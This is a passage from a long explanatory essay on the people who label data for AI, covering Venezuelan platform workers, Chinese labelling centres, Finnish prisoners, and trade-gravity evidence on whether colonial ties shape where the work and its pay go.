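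Venezuela had educated people with computers. Under Hugo Chávez, president from 1999 to 2013, the government widened access to education and gave schoolchildren free laptops. Then oil prices fell, and mismanagement and later US sanctions deepened the economic crisis. The currency lost nearly all its value. Melba, one of 38 data workers Posada interviewed for *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, had retired from the state oil company. She said her monthly pension was worth about one dollar and would not buy half a dozen eggs.

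Carmakers were investing heavily in self-driving cars at the same time, so they needed huge numbers of labelled street images. Florian Schmidt, a German researcher, called the timing "a freak coincidence". MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) reports his estimate that 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two labelling platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, by mid-2018, making up about 75 per cent of the platforms' workforces. Many of these accounts were probably inactive, as on other platforms.

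Other evidence ties the influx to the crisis. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) compares two rounds of a survey of workers on the platform CrowdFlower in ten countries. Between the rounds, the share of Venezuelans who spent more than 40 hours a week on the platform rose from 9.6 to 19.5 per cent. No other country's working hours changed as much.

The main attraction was pay in dollars. By 2023 the minimum wage was below $4 a month, while a basic basket of food cost $493.53, according to Torres in *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere*. Solving 1,000 captchas usually paid $0.50 to $1.50. At ten seconds per captcha, that would be 18 to 54 cents an hour, but a few days of this work could still pay more than a month at the minimum wage.

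Cheap public services also helped. None of Posada's interviewees paid directly for electricity or water, though both could fail for days. Schmidt attributes the boom to "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure", which is fair if "good" means better than in most equally poor countries.

Torres adds that Uber and the delivery company Rappi did not operate in Venezuela, so people could not drive or deliver for them instead. Surveyed workers in Venezuela were also more likely to have heard about data work from someone they knew (41 per cent, compared with 18 per cent across Latin America).

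Spanish, the language that colonial rule left, gave workers little advantage. Platforms wrote their instructions in English, and most of Posada's interviewees knew it so poorly that they relied on translation software and one another. Even clients who want Spanish may prefer the Spanish spoken in Spain. Mushro (2025) reports in *From Double to Triple Burden* that recordings made there can pay over three times as much as Latin American ones. Mushro is affiliated with a company that sells data annotation and may know its prices, but gives little detail about them.

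### Families, neighbours and currency traders

In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) recalls setting out to study data work across Latin America, but most of the workers who turned up were in Venezuela. The interviews, held between February and August 2021, were mostly with people from online groups for data workers, so they may exaggerate how much such groups matter.

None of the interviewees lived alone, and platform work usually provided most or all of the household's income. María and Rogelio shared two computers with their children. The parents worked more or less full time, and the children took over when their parents were cooking lunch or sore from sitting. In other families, one person stayed online while relatives, mostly women, did the housework. Wilmar's mother-in-law cooked, cleaned and bathed the children from Monday to Friday.

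Every kind of job depends on housework, but platform work needs an unusual amount of support because tasks can appear at any hour and vanish within seconds. Workers are not paid for the time they spend waiting. Neighbours also provided services that the state did not. In one neighbourhood, residents chose someone to run the pump that filled their wells each morning. Posada concludes that platforms leave workers and their communities to bear the costs and risks of the work. This is convincing for the waiting time, but the water supply had failed for reasons unrelated to AI.

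*Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) describes a network of intermediaries that workers also relied on to get paid. A typical worker received dollars or cryptocurrency in an online wallet, sold them to a local trader for bolívares, and spent the bolívares before they lost value. Some workers joined private groups that charged $3 to $5 a month, vetted the traders and ran bots that announced new tasks. Members had to give their home address, which the organisers checked against the electoral register.

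One platform's wallet also checked identities with face recognition software, which is often less accurate for people with darker skin. Roberto, a Black worker, waited a month for approval while moderators threatened to close unverified accounts.

### Argentina and Brazil

If Spanish rule explained Venezuela's role, Argentina should look similar. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, gave the same questionnaire to data workers in both countries and in Brazil, a former Portuguese colony:

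| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| National income per person, 2022 | $12,932 | $9,455 | $3,459 |
| Women | 30 per cent | 64 per cent | 36 per cent |
| University degree | 41 per cent | 43 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Data work is the main source of income | 31 per cent | 34 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Earnings go mainly on necessities | 20 per cent | 34 per cent | 68 per cent |
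| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |

The Venezuelan answers come from the same fieldwork as the four-country study that included Madagascar, and the results were similar. The researchers posted the questionnaire on the platforms as a paid task, so it may have missed people who had given up for lack of work.

Argentina also had high inflation, and its data workers wanted dollars too. But $83 was only about a seventh of the average wage for registered employees in Argentina, whereas $70 was about half the average Venezuelan wage. Most Argentine data workers therefore treated the work as a sideline, and over half mainly saved what they earned from it. Argentina also has at least one contractor that gives disadvantaged people office jobs labelling data. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes how its employees had to use their own and their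 relatives' identity cards to train software that detects fake cards.

Brazil's economy was more stable, and the work attracted people whom the formal labour market served badly. Nearly two thirds of the women in the sample were looking after children, and women made up almost three quarters of the workers with no other job.

Argentina and Venezuela are both Spanish-speaking former colonies of Spain, yet Venezuelans depend far more on outsourced AI work. Venezuela's recent crisis explains that difference better than Spanish rule does.

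Colonial ties do not explain who buys the labour either. Venezuelans often solved captchas for platforms based in Russia, which has never ruled any part of Latin America. Casilli and colleagues call the region's dependence on American clients a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the 1823 declaration in which the United States warned European powers against further colonisation in the Americas. The United States later used the doctrine to justify its own interventions. It had strong influence in Venezuela, where US companies pumped much of the oil from the 1920s until the country nationalised the industry in 1976. That influence is closer to what Nkrumah called neo-colonialism than to a legacy of Spanish rule.

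American clients did not need Venezuelans in particular. One platform limited them to 10 per cent of the tasks in each international project, partly because it considered their work poor. Tubaro and colleagues attribute the problems to power cuts, slow connections and old computers.

### After the boom

Uber bought Spare5's owner in 2019 and restricted access to the platform. Many Venezuelans switched to Remotasks, whose owner, Scale AI, had begun recruiting in Venezuela that year. In 2020 Scale launched Remotasks Plus, for which it promised training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. Within months it stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week. It cut bonuses in early 2021 and closed the programme that April, telling workers it had been an experiment.

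Remotasks gave researchers its records of hours, quality and pay for every Venezuelan in the programme. This complete coverage makes the records better evidence than complaints from a few workers. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro report that the workforce grew steadily in 2020 and that many people came to rely on the programme for most of their income. They also found that the criteria for bonuses and penalties were unclear, and that participation fell as conditions worsened.

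Scale told MIT Technology Review that Venezuelans on Remotasks earned an average of a little more than 90 cents an hour. The magazine's reporter in Venezuela earned 11 cents in two hours, but the two hours included a tutorial, and beginners are slow. Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026) puts the low end of the pay Posada found at 50 cents an hour.

Simple tasks have since become scarcer. AI companies now need fewer simple labels and more specialised evaluation, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Venezuela*. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya trained as an oil engineer in Venezuela, moved to Colombia in 2019 and lived for a time on about $70 a week from the platform Appen. *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* describes her rushing to her computer at each alert to compete for tasks worth 5 to 25 cents. Amazon's MTurk, the pioneer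 of this kind of platform, has also closed, as In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* reported in October 2026. Most of its workers lived in the United States, so its closure probably mattered less to Venezuelans than the earlier ones.

In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York. Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez became interim president within days, and the two countries restored diplomatic relations on 5 March, according to the EUAA's *Aftermath of US intervention*. Just after the capture, Morgan Lewis warned companies in *Compliance Landscape in Venezuela Following Nicolás Maduro's Removal from Power* (2026) that all US sanctions were still in force, but by mid-February Washington had eased some of them. Teachers and nurses were still earning less than $200 a month, Michigan Public (2026)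 reported, after a year in which inflation reached 500 per cent.

Fewer sanctions could make it easier and cheaper for workers to receive their pay, and a recovery in local wages would give people less reason to use the platforms. It is too early to tell whether either has happened. The intervention cannot be the reason Venezuelans work for American clients, because they began doing so in large numbers around 2017.

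### China's inland labelling centres

Chinese AI companies are mostly in rich cities such as Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen, and they can hire Chinese speakers for much less elsewhere in the country. In 2018 the search company Baidu opened a labelling base in Taiyuan, the capital of the coal province of Shanxi, with support from the provincial authorities. The next year Alibaba's charitable foundation and its partners began setting up labelling centres in poor counties, starting in Guizhou in the south-west, to create jobs for women who might otherwise have left to work on the coast. This is impact sourcing, much like Sama's in Nairobi, but with a domestic buyer.

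The central government then made labelling part of its industrial policy. It recognised "AI trainer" as an occupation in 2020, and in 2024 the National Data Administration chose seven cities for labelling bases: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. In January 2025 the government published a plan for the industry to grow by more than 20 per cent a year until 2027. Local governments typically attract firms with cheap offices, subsidies and training.

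Five of the seven cities are provincial capitals, and Haikou is on an island, so the official bases are not all in the poor interior. The small centres in rural counties probably show more clearly how companies look for cheap labour.

In *How Cheap Labor Drives China's A.I. Ambitions* (2018), Li Yuan of The New York Times described labelling firms in small towns whose workers earned a few hundred dollars a month, roughly what other local jobs paid. Their pay was well above what Malagasy data workers earned a few years later. The work also let people stay near their families.

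Student interns have less choice. Rest of World's *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* (2023) reported that vocational schools were sending students to labelling centres for internships they needed to graduate. Under national rules, interns should in principle get at least 80 per cent of the normal pay for the job, but a student who complains may risk not getting a diploma. This gives the school a kind of power over its students that a contractor in Nairobi does not have over its employees.

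The technology companies probably gain most from this arrangement, because they own the finished models. Contractors take a share of the price, sometimes at several levels of subcontracting, while inland governments get jobs for their regions and some tax revenue. There seems to be no public breakdown of a Chinese contract to compare with OpenAI's $12.50 an hour.

China was never wholly a colony, but foreign powers controlled parts of it. From the 1840s they forced it to open "treaty ports" such as Shanghai to their trade, and Japan later occupied large areas, including Shenyang and Datong. The economist Ruixue Jia found in 2014 that former treaty ports grew faster than comparable places after China's market reforms. Foreign domination may therefore help explain why some of the buyers' cities are rich.

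Chinese policy is a more direct cause of the gap between coast and interior. The reforms put the first special economic zones in coastal cities. The household registration system limits rural migrants' access to schools and public services in cities, which can make it harder to move for a better-paid job. These policies created a supply of inexpensive educated workers without foreign rule.

### Finnish prisoners

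Finnish has only about five million native speakers, nearly all of them in rich countries. Vainu, a Helsinki company that collects information about businesses, needed people to read Finnish articles and label them by topic. It had used Amazon's platform for English, but found hardly anyone there who could do the work in Finnish. Angela Chen reported in The Verge's *Inmates in Finland are training AI as part of prison labor* (2019) that Vainu had turned to the national prison agency. The company paid the agency for completed tasks, and the agency paid the prisoners.

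Metroc, another Finnish company, which runs a search engine for building projects, later had prisoners help train its software by reading short texts and answering questions about them. Morgan Meaker's *These Prisoners Are Training AI* (Wired, 2023) describes a woman in Hämeenlinna prison who earned €1.54 an hour for this work, in three-hour shifts. Prison officials presented the work as preparation for digital jobs after release.

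The prisoners' pay was worth about $1.67 an hour, within the $1.32 to $2 that OpenAI's labellers took home in Nairobi. But prisoners receive food and lodging, while the Kenyans had to pay for theirs. The prison also paid about the same for other work, so the rate reflects Finnish prison policy more than the value of labelling. Only a few prisons took part, so they account for very little of the world market.

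Finnish companies could not send data work to a poor country where many people speak their language, as French companies do in Madagascar, because Finland had no empire. Finland belonged to Sweden until 1809 and then to Russia until 1917, but neither period has any obvious connection with who labels its data. The case weakens the claim that cheap data work needs a colonial relationship. It also suggests that language affects where the work goes, and language is one of the main ways colonial rule could matter.

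### Few alternatives, whatever the reason

Inflation had made Venezuelan salaries almost worthless, Chinese interns needed to graduate, and Finnish prisoners could not leave. All of them could read and follow detailed instructions, and none had many better options. This suggests a rival to the colonial explanation, in which buyers look for educated people with few alternatives and do not care why they have so few. Casilli and colleagues come close to this explanation when they write that AI producers "tap into pools of disadvantage", which in their study include French women in badly paid part-time jobs. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, reports Posada's argument that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

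The rival explanation, that the work goes where graduates are poor, accounts well for how quickly it moves. Venezuela's colonial past was the same in 2010 and 2018, but the number of Venezuelans on platforms changed enormously. The explanation accounts less well for why French companies prefer Madagascar, since graduates are poor in many countries. It probably also works better for platforms than for contractors, whose staff need to talk to the client.

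Defenders of the colonial explanation can reply that colonial history is one reason people have few alternatives. *Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) takes this view, tracing the platforms to inequalities rooted in "coloniality". The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used this word for rankings of people, work and knowledge that outlive formal colonial rule.

The reply is strongest for Brazil, where Tubaro and colleagues name the unresolved legacy of slavery as one reason so many people in cities lack secure work. Portugal built the slave economy, but Brazil kept slavery for 66 years after independence, until 1888.

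The colonial explanation is weaker for Venezuela, which was rich by regional standards a century and a half after Spanish rule ended. One could argue that colonial rule left it with weak institutions, which then wasted the oil money. Norway also lives partly on oil and came through the same fall in prices without a collapse. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that Spanish rule made Venezuela's institutions weak. Otherwise any poor former colony would count as support for the theory, whatever had made it poor.

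Better evidence could distinguish between the two explanations. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda use French but were under Belgian rule, so researchers could ask whether French companies buy less outsourced AI work there than in former French colonies with similar wages, schooling and internet access. If they buy just as much, language matters more than the tie to France. If they buy no more there than in equally poor countries where few people speak French, the rival explanation would gain support.

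Sudden changes in wages would also test how much colonial ties matter. If wages in Madagascar rose well above those in comparable countries and French clients stayed, something other than cheap labour must be keeping them there. If the clients left within a few years, much as Scale lost interest in Venezuela, the colonial ties would look much weaker.

Neither comparison would show whether colonial rule created the shortage of alternatives. To find out, researchers would need to know where data workers grew up, and check whether more of them come from districts that had forced labour or few schools under colonial rule than from similar districts nearby. Platforms and contractors may hold some of this information, and the Remotasks records show that companies are sometimes willing to share such data.

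## What the cases share, and whether trade data show the same pattern

The Philippines and Madagascar sell most of their outsourced office work to a country that once ruled them. None of the other main cases follows that pattern:

| Place | Former ruler | Main buyers | Working language | Route to the workers | Owners of the firms in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados, 1980s and 1990s | Britain | United States | English | Data-entry firms | Largest firm American, some local |
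| Philippines | Spain, then the United States | United States | English | BPO firms and a large platform | Mostly foreign |
| India | Britain | United States | English | BPO firms and platforms | Mostly Indian |
| Kenya | Britain | United States | English | BPO firms, some platforms | Best-known firms foreign |
| Madagascar | France | France | French | BPO firms, some informal | Just over half French |
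| Venezuela | Spain | United States | English, often through translation software | Platforms | Foreign |
| China | Foreign powers, in parts of the country | China | Chinese | Labelling centres | Chinese |
| Finland | Sweden, then Russia | Finland | Finnish | Prisons | None, since the state runs the prisons |

In all eight places, buyers found people who could follow detailed instructions and had few better alternatives. In Barbados, the Philippines, India, Kenya and Madagascar, people work in the language of a country that once ruled theirs, whether or not that country buys the work. Ownership varies more, even between India and the Philippines, which both sell English-language work to American companies.

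American buyers of outsourced labour in Barbados, India and Kenya rely on English, which Britain brought to all three countries. Americans also speak English because of British colonisation, so this trade has colonial roots even though the United States never ruled these countries.

Counting the rows would be misleading because the cases were chosen for contrast, and all of them are places that have the work. A fair test also has to include the many former colonies that sell hardly any of it.

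### Three flows across the world

Casilli and colleagues combined the results from their four countries with earlier research to map three main flows of data work. In Asia, work moves from the Philippines, India and their neighbours to Europe and above all to the United States, which also has many data workers of its own. In Africa, it moves from Madagascar, Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon and Senegal to Europe. Intermediaries in Morocco and Tunisia handle administration and management for European clients, and a secondary flow goes through the Gulf states to China. In Latin America, work moves from Venezuela, Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Mexico to the United States, with a smaller flow to Europe.

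Casilli and colleagues conclude that this trade does not simply reproduce the old empires, and that historical legacies and present-day influences are "equally important". This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because the map shows the direction of each flow but not its size. Only the flow from Africa goes mainly to former colonial rulers, and even there the map fits French-speaking Africa better than Kenya. France once ruled all or most of each African country that the map links to Europe, while the best-known buyers of Kenyan work are American.

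### The gravity model, term by term

Trade statistics can be used to measure such links between countries. Since Jan Tinbergen in 1962, economists have used gravity models, named after Newton's law of gravitation, which predict that two countries will trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. If former colonies and their former rulers trade more than the model predicts, the extra trade is evidence of a colonial tie.

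Most gravity models deal with goods. Head, Mayer and Ries (2008), in *How Remote is the Offshoring Threat?*, adapted the method to services. They imagined a firm with a job to fill, which picks the cheapest candidate anywhere in the world after allowing for wages, productivity and the extra cost of getting work done at a distance. Adding up many such choices leads to an equation that, in simplified notation, looks like this:

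ln V = X + M − a ln D − bT + c₁C + c₂L + c₃S + u

V is the value of the services that one country sells to another in a year, and ln is the natural logarithm. If India is the seller and Britain the buyer, the other terms are:

- X, the exporter effect, covers everything that raises or lowers India's sales to all countries alike, such as the number of workers, their skills and their wages.
- M, the importer effect, covers everything that raises or lowers Britain's purchases from all countries alike, such as how many jobs its firms need to fill and how easily they can fill them elsewhere.
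- D is the distance between the two countries, and a is how sharply trade falls as distance grows.
- T is the time difference in hours, and b is its effect. This could go either way, because colleagues in a distant time zone are hard to reach but can keep work going overnight.
- C, L and S are links between the two countries. C is 1 if they have ever been in a colonial relationship and 0 if they have not. L does the same for a shared language, and S for legal systems with the same origin, such as English common law. The effects of these links are c₁, c₂ and c₃.
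- u, the error, is everything else about this particular pair.

Because V is in logarithms, a link with coefficient c multiplies trade by e^c, where e is about 2.718.

The exporter effect, X, already includes wages. If colonial rule made Indians poorer, and so cheaper for every buyer to hire, that influence is part of X and does not affect c₁, which measures only whether India sells more to Britain than to comparable buyers. Persistence studies address whether colonial rule made countries poor.

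### Services and colonial ties

Head and colleagues estimated the model for 65 countries from 1992 to 2006. Their main category, commercial services, includes computing, finance, accounting and call centres but leaves out transport, travel and government. In their preferred estimate, the colonial coefficient c₁ is 0.594. Since exp(0.594) is about 1.81, a colonial relationship goes with roughly 80 per cent more trade. The coefficient for goods is 0.357, which means about 43 per cent more. Converting the other coefficients in the same way gives these differences in trade:

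| Type of trade | Colonial relationship | Same legal origin | Shared language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial services | +81 per cent | +91 per cent | No clear effect |
| Goods | +43 per cent | +58 per cent | +13 per cent, weak evidence |
| Computer and information services | +95 per cent | +48 per cent | −28 per cent |
| Business services, including call centres | +60 per cent | +78 per cent | −51 per cent |
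| Financial services | +27 per cent | +63 per cent | No clear effect |

For commercial services, a shared legal origin matters at least as much as a colonial relationship. In many former colonies this link is a colonial legacy too, because Britain and France took their legal systems to their colonies. Britain has both links with India. The two coefficients add up to 1.24, so the model predicts about 3.5 times (exp(1.24)) as much trade with India as for a similar buyer with neither link. The United States never ruled India but also has English common law, so its predicted trade with India is 1.9 times that of a similar buyer with neither link. British rule may therefore have helped India sell to Americans as well as to the British.

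Distance gives another sense of scale. By 2006, a colonial relationship made up for being about 60 per cent farther away.

A shared language was associated with about twice as much trade in commercial services when Head and colleagues used only population and income in place of the exporter and importer effects. It made no clear difference when they included those effects. One possible reason is that some English-speaking countries sell a lot of services to all countries, which the exporter effect already captures. But this cannot explain why a shared language appears to halve trade in a category that includes call centres, one of the negative results that Head and colleagues themselves call "perverse".

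The model probably does not separate language well from the other links. Former rulers and colonies often share a language, so the colonial coefficient may include some of the effect of language. The language measure is also crude, because it counts a language as shared only if at least 9 per cent of people in both countries speak it, whereas a labelling company needs only a few hundred fluent employees. India, where about 11 per cent of people spoke English according to the 1991 census, would barely pass.

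The usual margin of error for the 81 per cent figure runs from about 60 to 105 per cent. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats trade between the same two countries in different years as largely separate evidence. Some persistence studies treat neighbouring districts in much the same way.

Gaps in the data are a more serious problem for the cases here. Kenya, Madagascar and Barbados are not among the 65 countries. The data also omit French imports of services from most of France's former African colonies, the trade most like Madagascar's. India exported an average of $25.7 billion in commercial services a year from 2000 to 2006, and the data cover only about $2.5 billion of that. The exporter effect corrects for this only if the gaps are similar for all of India's customers.

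The estimate also covers rich countries with colonial ties. Britain and the United States count as a colonial pair because the definition includes any colonial relationship in history. About a quarter of the observations for commercial services are trade between rich countries. Head and colleagues also ran the model without these observations, but reported only the effect of distance, not the effect of colonial ties. It seems safe to say that trade in services still followed colonial ties around 2000, but not that the same percentage applies to data work.

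### How colonial trade fades

In goods trade, these ties weaken after independence. Head, Mayer and Ries found this in *The erosion of colonial trade linkages after independence* (2010), using trade records for almost every country from 1948 to 2006. Before independence, colonies and their rulers traded 7.4 times as much as comparable countries with no colonial past. Trade changed little in the first few years after independence, unless the separation was hostile. Four decades after independence, it had fallen by about 65 per cent. After 60 years or more, it was still 31 per cent higher than between countries that had never had a colonial relationship.

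Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana are neighbours of similar size, but France ruled the first and Britain the second. When Côte d'Ivoire became independent in 1960, the ratio of its exports to France to its exports to Britain was 79 times the ratio expected from the sizes of the French and British economies. By 2006 it was 6 times the expected ratio. For Ghana's exports to Britain relative to France, the figure fell from 13 times at independence in 1957 to 1.9 times in 2006.

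Mauritius and Réunion help to separate the effect of independence from the effect of time. Britain took both islands from France in 1810 but soon returned Réunion, which has stayed French. Réunion's trade has stayed about 50 times more tilted towards France than the sizes of the two economies would suggest. Mauritius's exports leaned even more heavily towards Britain at independence in 1968, but since about 2000 its exports to Britain have been roughly what the sizes of the two markets would suggest.

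All the former colonies in the table of cases became independent in 1966 or earlier. If trade in services has followed the same pattern as trade in goods, their direct tie to the old ruler should be modest by now. The services study gives a single colonial coefficient for 1992 to 2006, so it does not show whether the tie was fading in services as well.

Head and colleagues suggest that "trading capital", such as business contacts between the two countries, is what fades. This does not fit French outsourcing in Madagascar well, because French companies began building it up in the 1990s, three decades after independence. Language and law can outlast old contacts and help people make new ones. In one of the estimates for goods, a shared language goes with 54 per cent more trade and a shared legal origin with 36 per cent more. Multiplied together with the remaining colonial effect of 31 per cent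 more trade, these figures imply that 60 years after independence, a former colony with both links would still trade about 2.8 times as much with its former ruler as comparable countries with none of these links trade with each other.

### Trade with the old ruler's neighbours

Colonial ties can also affect trade with countries that never ruled the colony. Berthou and Ehrhart (2013), in *Colonial Trade Spillovers*, examined goods trade from 1995 to 2007 between former British and French colonies and the 15 countries then in the European Union. After allowing for distance, language, law, migration and trade agreements, they found that these colonies traded about 40 per cent more with EU countries other than their former ruler, compared with countries outside the EU. This advantage has also shrunk over time.

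One explanation is that exporters learn from their first foreign market and meet buyers from nearby countries there. Consistent with this, Berthou and Ehrhart found that a former colony was more likely to start selling a product to other rich countries if it had already sold that product to its former ruler. Another explanation is that companies in neighbouring countries supply parts for the same product. A Renault factory in Morocco, for example, uses parts from Spain and Romania.

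Contacts could spread in a similar way in data work. Madagascar's contractors work mostly for French clients but also have some customers elsewhere in Europe. This pattern explains less about Kenya, whose main buyers are across the Atlantic. They probably chose Kenya more because its workers speak English than because of contacts that began in Britain.

### Hiring on platforms

On platforms, a client can hire someone abroad without knowing anyone in that country, so old business contacts should matter less. Horton, Kerr and Stanton (2018), in *Digital Labor Markets and Global Talent Flows*, studied contracts on Upwork, a large American freelance platform, up to 2014. About 90 per cent of the contracts crossed a border. These countries spent and earned the most across borders:

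| Largest employers | Spending, $ million | Largest suppliers | Earnings, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 965 | India | 340 |
| Australia | 138 | Philippines | 287 |
| United Kingdom | 93 | Ukraine | 118 |
| Canada | 87 | Russia | 89 |
| United Arab Emirates | 70 | Pakistan | 87 |

The five largest employers are Britain and four countries that it once ruled or protected. This could reflect the legacy of its empire, or simply that Upwork is an American website that started in English. Ukraine and Russia earned more than Pakistan, although neither was a British or American colony. American clients spent ten times as much abroad as British ones, so even an 80 per cent advantage for former British colonies in the British market would make little difference to their total earnings.

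Horton and colleagues also estimated a gravity model of spending that includes distance, income gaps, time zones, borders, language, past trade and membership of the World Trade Organization, but no variable for colonial ties. Spending was at least about three times as high where the employer's country was more than $10,000 per person richer than the worker's. A shared language was associated with roughly 23 per cent more spending, but this result did not hold up with other measures of language. Past trade in goods did little to predict spending.

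Earlier hiring on the platform itself predicted more. Other things being equal, a pair of countries with 10 per cent more business on the platform than another pair before 2011 had about 3.7 per cent more afterwards. First contacts can therefore have lasting effects even on a website open to almost anyone.

Migration may be another link between colonial history and online work. In data on 92 countries from 2005 to 2010, Horton and colleagues found that employers sent a larger share of their contracts to India when people of Indian origin made up more of their country's population. Each additional percentage point of the population was associated with about one additional percentage point of the contracts. This association was half as large when one very active firm in the United Arab Emirates was excluded.

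An earlier study by Ejaz Ghani with Kerr and Stanton found that employers with Indian names were more likely than others to hire in India. Applicants did not know the employer's ethnicity, so the difference probably came from the employers' choices. British rule created some Indian communities abroad, for example by sending indentured labourers to Trinidad and Fiji. Many other Indians abroad, including most of those in the Gulf today, moved for work after independence. The result shows that personal ties affect online hiring, but only some of those ties come from colonial rule.

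*Is the online gig economy beyond national reach?* (van Slageren, Herrmann and Frenken, 2022) analysed 28,539 hirings in Europe on a platform for programmers, designers, translators and other skilled freelancers. Clients tended to hire in countries with lower pay, but also in nearby ones. Countries with a common official language had about 1.6 times as many hirings between them as otherwise expected, and leaving out translation jobs did not change this. The effect on spending was similar in size but statistically uncertain.

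This study has no colonial variable either, but it helps separate the effect of a shared language from that of colonial history, because many European countries that share an official language, such as Germany and Austria, were never coloniser and colony. A shared language therefore seems to matter even without colonial ties, and even on a platform where most people can write to each other in English.

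Van Slageren and colleagues found no effect from differences in institutional quality between countries, and suggest that platforms replace national rules with their own terms and conditions. Shared law might therefore matter less on platforms than it did in the services data, although institutional quality is not the same as legal origin. This would be another reason to expect a weaker colonial influence on platform work than on BPO work.

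*Trade, competition and welfare in global online labour markets* (Gomez-Herrera, Martens and Mueller-Langer, 2017) likewise found that most employers on the British platform PeoplePerHour were in rich countries and many workers were in poor ones. Employers seemed to prefer workers in their own country, but most of that preference disappeared after the study allowed for where people with the right skills lived.

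No published estimate appears to isolate data work. Trade statistics combine it with other computer or business services, and most of the trade data here predate the boom in labelling for AI. The platform studies also deal mainly with other jobs. On Upwork, software and web development accounted for more than half of spending, while administrative support, the category closest to data entry, accounted for about a tenth.

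Researchers with access to platform records could test the role of colonial ties directly without much difficulty. Horton and colleagues took most of their country variables from CEPII, a French economics institute whose data also cover colonial relationships. Researchers could add a variable for these relationships to the same model and run it separately for labelling and similar tasks.

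## How pay and opportunity are divided between countries

Trade statistics do not show how much of the money that crosses a border reaches the people who do the work. A Kenyan and an American can label the same pictures to the same standard and earn very different amounts. The better-paid jobs in AI are also much harder to get in some countries than in others.

### A rate for each country

Companies that use labour platforms often set a different rate for each country. Rojas reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that Scale AI promises hourly pay at or above the minimum wage wherever it operates. This ties pay to local wages, although a correct label is worth the same to the buyer wherever the worker lives. Scale may not be keeping this promise. SOMO cites a 2025 investigation in which Filipinos who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale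 said they earned less than the legal minimum.

Few published figures compare the same task in two countries. CIPIT cites 2022 figures of $1.46 an hour for a low rate in Kenya and more than $10 for similar workers in North America or Europe, at least 6.8 times as much. Most things cost much less in Kenya, so the gap in what the pay will buy is smaller.

A newer comparison comes from India, where start-ups pay people to film their hands at work so that robots can learn from the footage. Annanya Sarthak, the founder of one such company, Awign, says the same data would cost at least three times as much in the United States, according to *时薪多1块8，工人亲手教AI抢自己饭碗* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An hour of unlabelled Indian footage sells for over $7, which implies an American price of at least $21. Sarthak sells the Indian footage, and so has an interest in stressing the difference,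 but the comparison is at least between prices for the same product.

Buyers can keep rates close to local wages because far more people want the work than can get it. Sama alone had 40,000 applicants waiting in Nairobi. Platforms have considerable power over pay in rich countries too. Arindrajit Dube and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a client on Amazon's MTurk who cut a task's pay by 10 per cent would lose only about 1 per cent of the workers willing to do it. Most of those workers lived in the United States, where someone unhappy with the pay is more likely to find another job.

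Workers also need a way to receive the money. Chan, Okolo and colleagues noted in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) that MTurk paid only into American bank accounts or in Amazon gift cards. Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan data worker in Colombia, told Rojas that one company failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after it updated its payroll software. She could not name the company because she had signed a confidentiality agreement.

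### When a platform leaves a country

In March 2024 Remotasks blocked users in Kenya. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* quotes an email in which the platform said it was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from 8 March and would pay for completed work. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) reports that Remotasks shut down thousands of accounts in African countries. Kenyan employers normally have to give a month's notice of redundancy, but Remotasks treated its workers as self-employed.

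Scale later told Rojas that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but that it had closed accounts because their owners had broken its rules. But the email had given location as the reason, and rule-breaking by individuals can hardly explain why a whole country lost access at once. Scale also said it had paid for all completed tasks. Workers say it still owes them money, and in 2025 the Data Labelers Association was considering legal action.

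A black market has since developed in accounts from better-placed countries. Outlier, Scale's platform for training chatbots, accepts workers in only 61 countries, according to the Nigerian technology site Techpoint Africa. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group, run from a Kenyan phone number, that offered verified Outlier accounts supposedly based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. In this trade, the registered owner and the person who does the tasks share the pay.

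Someone in Nairobi who works through a Philippine account does the same tasks in the same language as a Filipino worker, and needs the account only because of the platform's rules. But account fraud also gives Scale a reason to distrust whole countries, so the trade in accounts may help keep those countries shut out of the platform.

### Doctors, lawyers and programmers

As chatbots improved, AI companies began to need people who could judge a diagnosis or a contract clause. These experts earn far more than general data workers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared the median hourly rates that platforms advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026:

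| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

General work pays much less, though the range is wide. The annotators in Noida make less than a dollar an hour if they work about 200 hours a month. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) reports a rate of $15 an hour for annotators in the Philippines whom companies hire through Deel, a cross-border payroll firm. That hourly rate is higher than Manila's daily minimum wage, which was about $12 in 2025. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers. Companies can therefore choose to pay people in poor countries well above local rates.

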